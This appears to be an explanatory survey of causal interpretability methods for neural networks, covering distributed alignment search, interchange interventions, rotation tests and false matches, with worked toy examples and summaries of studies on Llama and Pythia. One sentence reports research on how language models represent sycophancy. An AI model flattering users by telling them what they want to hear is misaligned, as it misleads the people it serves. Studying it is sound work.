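Interchange interventions test whether changing a variable's value changes the network's answer as a hypothesized algorithm predicts. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and replaces part of its activations with the corresponding part from a source input. Choosing which part to replace is difficult because a network rarely stores one variable in one neuron. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a set of coordinates in which the replacement works.

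They illustrate it with a tiny network that decides whether two statements, P and Q, are both true. The network codes true as 1 and false as 0, and turns the pair $(p, q)$ by 20 degrees to get two hidden values:

$$h_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ.$$

It answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. When P is false and Q is true, the hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) and the output is −1.20. When both are true, they are (0.60, 1.28) and the output is 0.08.

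Suppose the first of these inputs is the base and the second is the source, and the aim is to make P true in the base. Copying $h_1$ from the source gives (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, so the network still answers "false". The swap failed because each hidden value mixes P and Q. DAS instead makes the swap in three steps:

1. Rotate both hidden vectors by −20 degrees. They become (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the first coordinate now holds P alone.
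2. Copy the first coordinate from the source to the base, which gives (1, 1).
3. Rotate the result by +20 degrees, back into the network's own coordinates. The hidden values are (0.60, 1.28), the output is 0.08, and the network answers "true".

The rotation in DAS is only a change of coordinates, because the last rotation would exactly undo the first if the copying step were removed. A rotation test does not undo its rotation.

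A rotation test on the same network would show that it reads from the plane, since rotating the hidden vector when both statements are true can move the output anywhere between −3.80 and 0.20. But the changes under rotation can't show whether the network computes "and" or "or". If the constant were −0.3 instead of −1.8, the network would compute "or", and every rotation would change the output by exactly the same amount as before. Swapping distinguishes the two, because making P true when both statements are false gives an output of −0.52 in the "and" network and 0.98 in the "or" network.

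In real networks nobody knows the angle beforehand, so DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights frozen. The hypothesized algorithm determines the target output for each swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network produces that output.

Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The correct answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "false" for (A, B, C, C). With 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached 100 percent accuracy in the first layer for an algorithm that checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. The best search over groups of neurons reached 60 percent, and chance is about 50 percent. These figures were measured on the swaps used for training, not on new ones.

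They then tried to split the subspace for "the first pair is equal" into parts that identify the objects. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent, so the network seems to have stored the relation itself. In the entailment model, where the subspace held the identities of two words, accuracy on the same test was at least 97 percent. Swaps alone had not revealed this difference, because both subspaces behaved like the hypothesized relation in almost every swap.

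### What each intervention establishes

| Intervention | What happens to the subspace's content | What a clear effect supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | Turns in an arbitrary direction | The component is sensitive to the subspace | Whether natural content matters, and what it represents |
| Ablation | Disappears, or becomes the average | The content contributed to the result on these inputs | Which variable the content represents |
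| Steering | Gains a chosen vector | A push in this direction can change the output | Whether the network normally uses the direction |
| Interchange intervention | Comes from another input | The content has the effects of the hypothesized variable in the tested swaps | Whether a different variable would have the same effects |
| Rotation by a predicted angle | Turns to where another value should be | The component uses the predicted arrangement of values | Whether later components use the result in the same way |

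*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies how language models represent whether an answer is correct, divides the work similarly. It uses steering to check whether a direction has a causal effect, DAS to find how few dimensions carry the effect, and erasure, a form of ablation, to check whether the subspace is necessary.

The network for "P and Q" shows why these are separate questions. In terms of the two statements, its output is

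$$1.28\,p + 0.60\,q - 1.8.$$

Setting $p$ to zero makes the network answer "false" every time. A network that ignored Q and repeated P would do the same, so this ablation can't distinguish the two. Steering can be more misleading. If Q is false, the answer should be "false" whether or not P is true. But if both statements are false, adding 2 along P's direction pushes $p$ beyond any value it has on real inputs. The output is then 2.56 − 1.8 = 0.76, and the network answers "true".

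### Rotating by a predicted angle

A rotation can test much more if the experimenter predicts what a particular angle should do. Suppose the model arranges the seven weekdays evenly around a circle of radius $r$, so that day $d$ has the content

$$a_d = r\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right).$$

Rotating this vector by 360°/7, or about 51.4°, gives the vector for the next day. If the model uses the circle to produce its answer, the answer should change from Monday to Tuesday.

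One can make the same prediction for a head's match score. Suppose the head looks for earlier tokens with the same weekday as the current one, and its read vector for a token with day $e$ points toward that day's place on the circle. The plane then contributes an amount proportional to

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(d - e)}{7},$$

which is 1 for the same day, 0.62 for days one apart, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. At a Monday token, the contribution is highest for other Monday tokens. After a turn of 51.4 degrees, it should be 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and −0.22 for Sunday.

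This is a stronger test because it can fail in many ways. One step backward should favor Sunday, and two steps forward should favor Wednesday. Halfway through the first step forward, Monday and Tuesday should be tied. After seven steps, the original scores should return. A head that read the plane for some unrelated reason would be unlikely to follow this whole pattern. The turned vectors also represent content that the model produces naturally.

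The experimenter has to rotate around the center of the circle, which usually isn't the origin. The days also have to be in order and evenly spaced, which the experimenter can check on the documents used for fitting. If the spacing is uneven, the measured angle between two days is a better prediction than 51.4 degrees. As a control, the experimenter can make the same rotations in another plane with equal energy. A second copy of the weekday in the complement can keep the score near the old day, so a partial shift doesn't necessarily refute the claim.

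### A weekday circle that the model doesn't add on

Engels and colleagues showed that language models represent weekdays and months in circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) set out to extend this work by studying how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What day is three days after Friday?" The model could plausibly rotate Friday's vector three steps around the weekday circle, or about 154 degrees. They tested this idea mainly by patching and substituting content.

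First, they used DAS to find where the addition happens. At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the subspace content that represented the starting day or month changed the answer as predicted in more than 95 percent of cases, and so did swapping the content that represented the number to add. Immediately after that MLP, the accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, and swapping the content that represented the result began to change the answer as predicted. The model therefore seems to do the addition in layer 18. But circular probes couldn't reliably find the weekday circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

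Feucht and colleagues then patched content from one task into another. They expected content from "6+8=" to make the model answer a question about months with "February", because 14 is two more than 12. Such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy. Patching from a question about months into an addition problem made the model give the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and never made it answer with a month. Patches from questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, even though both sums correspond to September.

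These results suggest that the model adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum into a month or weekday. For some questions it got wrong, only the conversion seems to have failed. The model couldn't correctly name the month twenty months after October, but patching from such questions into addition problems produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 percent of cases.

The sum also has a circular representation, but its periods belong to base-10 arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues build on work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, among others, which found that language models represent numbers with several periodic features. For a period $T$, the sum $n$ has the angle $360^\circ \times n/T$ in its own plane. Probes trained on addition problems recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Adding one should therefore correspond to simultaneous turns of 180 degrees in the period-2 plane,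 72 degrees in the period-5 plane and 36 degrees in the period-10 plane. Turning only one of them would leave the planes representing different sums.

Feucht and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They replaced the content of these planes with content for a chosen sum, and the model's predictions shifted toward the matching month, weekday or hour. This was not a pure rotation, because they also scaled the radius up by a factor of 10. They interpret the need for such a large factor as a sign that these features alone may not fully control the later layers. A mismatch in units could be part of the reason. Their formula measures each step in the units of the probe's output but takes the step along a normalized vector, so the probe's reading may change by less than intended. Rotating the content of the planes without changing the radius would show how much the angle alone affects the predictions.

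Randomly rotating the weekday circle at the token for "Friday" could well change a head's score and the final answer, because the model has to get the starting day from some representation. Such a change would not show that the model adds days by moving around that circle.

### Causal effects don't determine meaning

Even when a swap changes the answer as predicted, the subspace may encode something other than the variable it is named after. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* used DAS to find a subspace for "arithmetic truth" in three language models that had to verify arithmetic. Interventions on this subspace could turn a model's wrong predictions into correct ones. But on new examples, a probe trained to read the truth from the subspace performed at chance, while a probe trained to read the model's own prediction had perfect accuracy.

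The subspace apparently held the answer the model was about to give. If a model is usually right, this label is hard to distinguish from the true answer, because the two differ only where the model makes mistakes. The test examples must have included many mistakes, because otherwise the truth could have been decoded from a subspace that held the prediction with accuracy well above chance. Asking the models to reason step by step improved their answers by bypassing the subspace. A head that read from this subspace would pass a rotation test whether the subspace was labeled as holding the prediction or the truth.

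Another problem appears when moving content to a new prompt. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke separates four kinds of evidence about an attention head: that removing the head damages a task, that a probe can read task information from its activation, that restoring the activation repairs the damage, and that moving the activation into another prompt transfers the computation. The study covers three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of short problems, such as arithmetic, comparisons and clock times.

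In a Qwen model, removing five heads lowered the log probability of the correct answer to clock problems by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for any other kind of problem. Probes could identify the kind of problem from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's tokens reversed 82 percent of the damage from ablation, compared with only 6 percent at the answer's tokens. A natural interpretation is that this head determines which operation the model performs.

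Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt that asked for addition into a matched prompt that asked for subtraction. The log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the copied activation came from a control prompt with the same computation. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt, and the copying didn't switch the operation.

No head Quirke tested showed a clean transfer, though Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem. The method could detect some reusable states, since it recovered known task vectors when the target prompt left the task unspecified. But in small transformers Quirke trained for comparison, it recovered a state that could override the prompt's operation in only one of three training runs. A transferable signal may therefore exist in components Quirke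 didn't test, or in a form the method misses.

### When one head isn't the right unit

The claim that a head computes with a variable also assumes that the computation belongs to that head. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tested this assumption in transformers trained on artificial sequences, each generated by several independent hidden factors. The transformers represented each factor in its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, so one might expect a separate head for each factor.

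The task doesn't require each factor to have its own head. A factor's update determines only the heads' combined contribution, so they can divide the work in many ways. For instance, if an update needs a total weight of 1 on the previous token, one head could supply all of it, or two heads could supply 0.7 and 0.3 while also contributing to another factor's update. In the study, some heads specialized in one factor, some jointly handled one, and some contributed to several. The pattern depended on the factors, the number of heads and the course of training.

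Rotating a shared head's input within either of two factors' subspaces could change the head's score. Both results could correctly identify what the head reads without showing that it performs a complete update. To recover the computation, the study combines the attention patterns of all heads with what each head writes into a given subspace. This combination matched the theory even when the individual attention patterns looked uninterpretable.

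Language models show signs of the same arrangement. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the pieces that span several heads in their small model as weak evidence that the heads share computations. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives a more direct example. It distinguishes three forms of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The form with the most compact subspace had no attention head of its own and depended on heads that the other forms also use. A small subspace therefore doesn't guarantee that a small part of the network performs the computation.

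### Matching any algorithm to any network

The evidence from a swap also depends on which coordinates the experimenter may use. DAS allows only orthogonal maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if one allows any reversible map, however complicated. They prove that such a map can then match any algorithm to any network, with every swap giving the predicted answer, if five conditions hold:

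- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- The hidden state at every layer still identifies the input.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The rough explanation is that a complicated enough map can calculate the algorithm's variables itself, because each hidden state identifies its input. After the swap, the map can return whichever hidden state makes the later layers produce the desired answer. The match is then very little evidence about the network, since the map's own calculations can produce it.

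Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks in place of the rotation. They tested Pythia language models on the name task that Makelov and colleagues had used with GPT-2 small. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results for the 410-million-parameter model before training and at every stage of it, although the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. The maps also matched the algorithm to Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can solve the task.

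One of the two main replies is to test the map on values absent from its training data. In the same study, the maps failed when the test sentences used new names, so they had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. Testing on new sentences with familiar names did not reveal this.

The other reply is to restrict the map. A rotation can't compute a variable that the network hasn't already encoded along some direction, so a successful swap is stronger evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem's problem doesn't arise for linear maps, and in their experiments the results for rotations tracked the model's ability more closely. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) defends its use of DAS this way. It uses only a linear subspace, measures how often cruder swaps and random subspaces succeed, and reports only how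 far DAS exceeds those rates.

The restriction to linear maps assumes that the network represents the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no clear counterexample in a pretrained large language model, but it cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a plainly nonlinear form. In such a network, DAS could miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear representations, and they have no general rule for balancing a map's complexity against its accuracy.

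Even when the search is limited to rotations, it has more subspaces to choose from in a wide network. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks, it gained no accuracy in small ones, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. An untrained network of the same size is therefore a useful baseline.

### False matches with linear maps

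*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose one direction in a model separates inputs by some feature, while a second, unrelated direction affects the output. A linear map can combine the two so that a swap converts a difference along the first direction into a change along the second. This resembles the dormant-pathway illusion, but here both directions can be active on ordinary text.

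To demonstrate it, they searched Pythia-1B for a grammatical rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They used a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates, and swaps in these coordinates strongly shifted the model's verbs as the false rule predicted. Swaps based on a rotation alone had a less consistent effect.

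The second case is harder to dismiss because researchers had seriously proposed the variable. It represents the one that people carry from the ones column to the tens column when they add numbers like 27 and 64. Earlier work had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations alone. Using the slightly more flexible map revealed a plane where swaps changed the sum by 10, as predicted. But removing that plane lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random planes left it at 99.12 percent, give or take 0.13. The small drop may be a real effect, and later layers could have compensated for the removal, but addition seems to depend very little on the plane.

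The problem shows up on a map of the plane, which the researchers made by moving the content to points all over it and recording the model's answer at each one. For a real feature (whether the subject is singular or plural), each group of inputs already lay in the region where the model produces the matching verb form. For the false features, both groups lay in the region where the answer didn't change. The groups differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer depended on the other diagonal. For a head's score, the equivalent warning sign is natural content that varies only at right angles to the read vector.

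*Parasite Features* also proves that false matches can occur with pure rotations, though under stricter conditions. Restricting the map to rotations therefore makes a match more informative but not conclusive. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if an algorithm and a network agree under every corresponding intervention, this agreement doesn't show where the network represents each variable, so a claim about location needs a separate condition.

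The carry has been hard to isolate in other models too. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used linear probes to read carries from the activations of Olmo 3 7B. But swaps using a version of DAS produced the complete answer expected from a changed carry in only 1.6 percent of 64 test pairs after the first stage of post-training, and in 12.5 percent for the final model. Copying activations directly never produced that answer. Dalton counted a swap as successful only if the right digit changed and all the others stayed the same, a stricter standard than requiring a change in the expected direction.

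These failures could come from a poor choice of layers or a nonlinear representation. The models also may not use a carry at all. Llama 3.1 8B seems to represent the whole sum at several periods, and a model that adds this way may have no separate carry variable.
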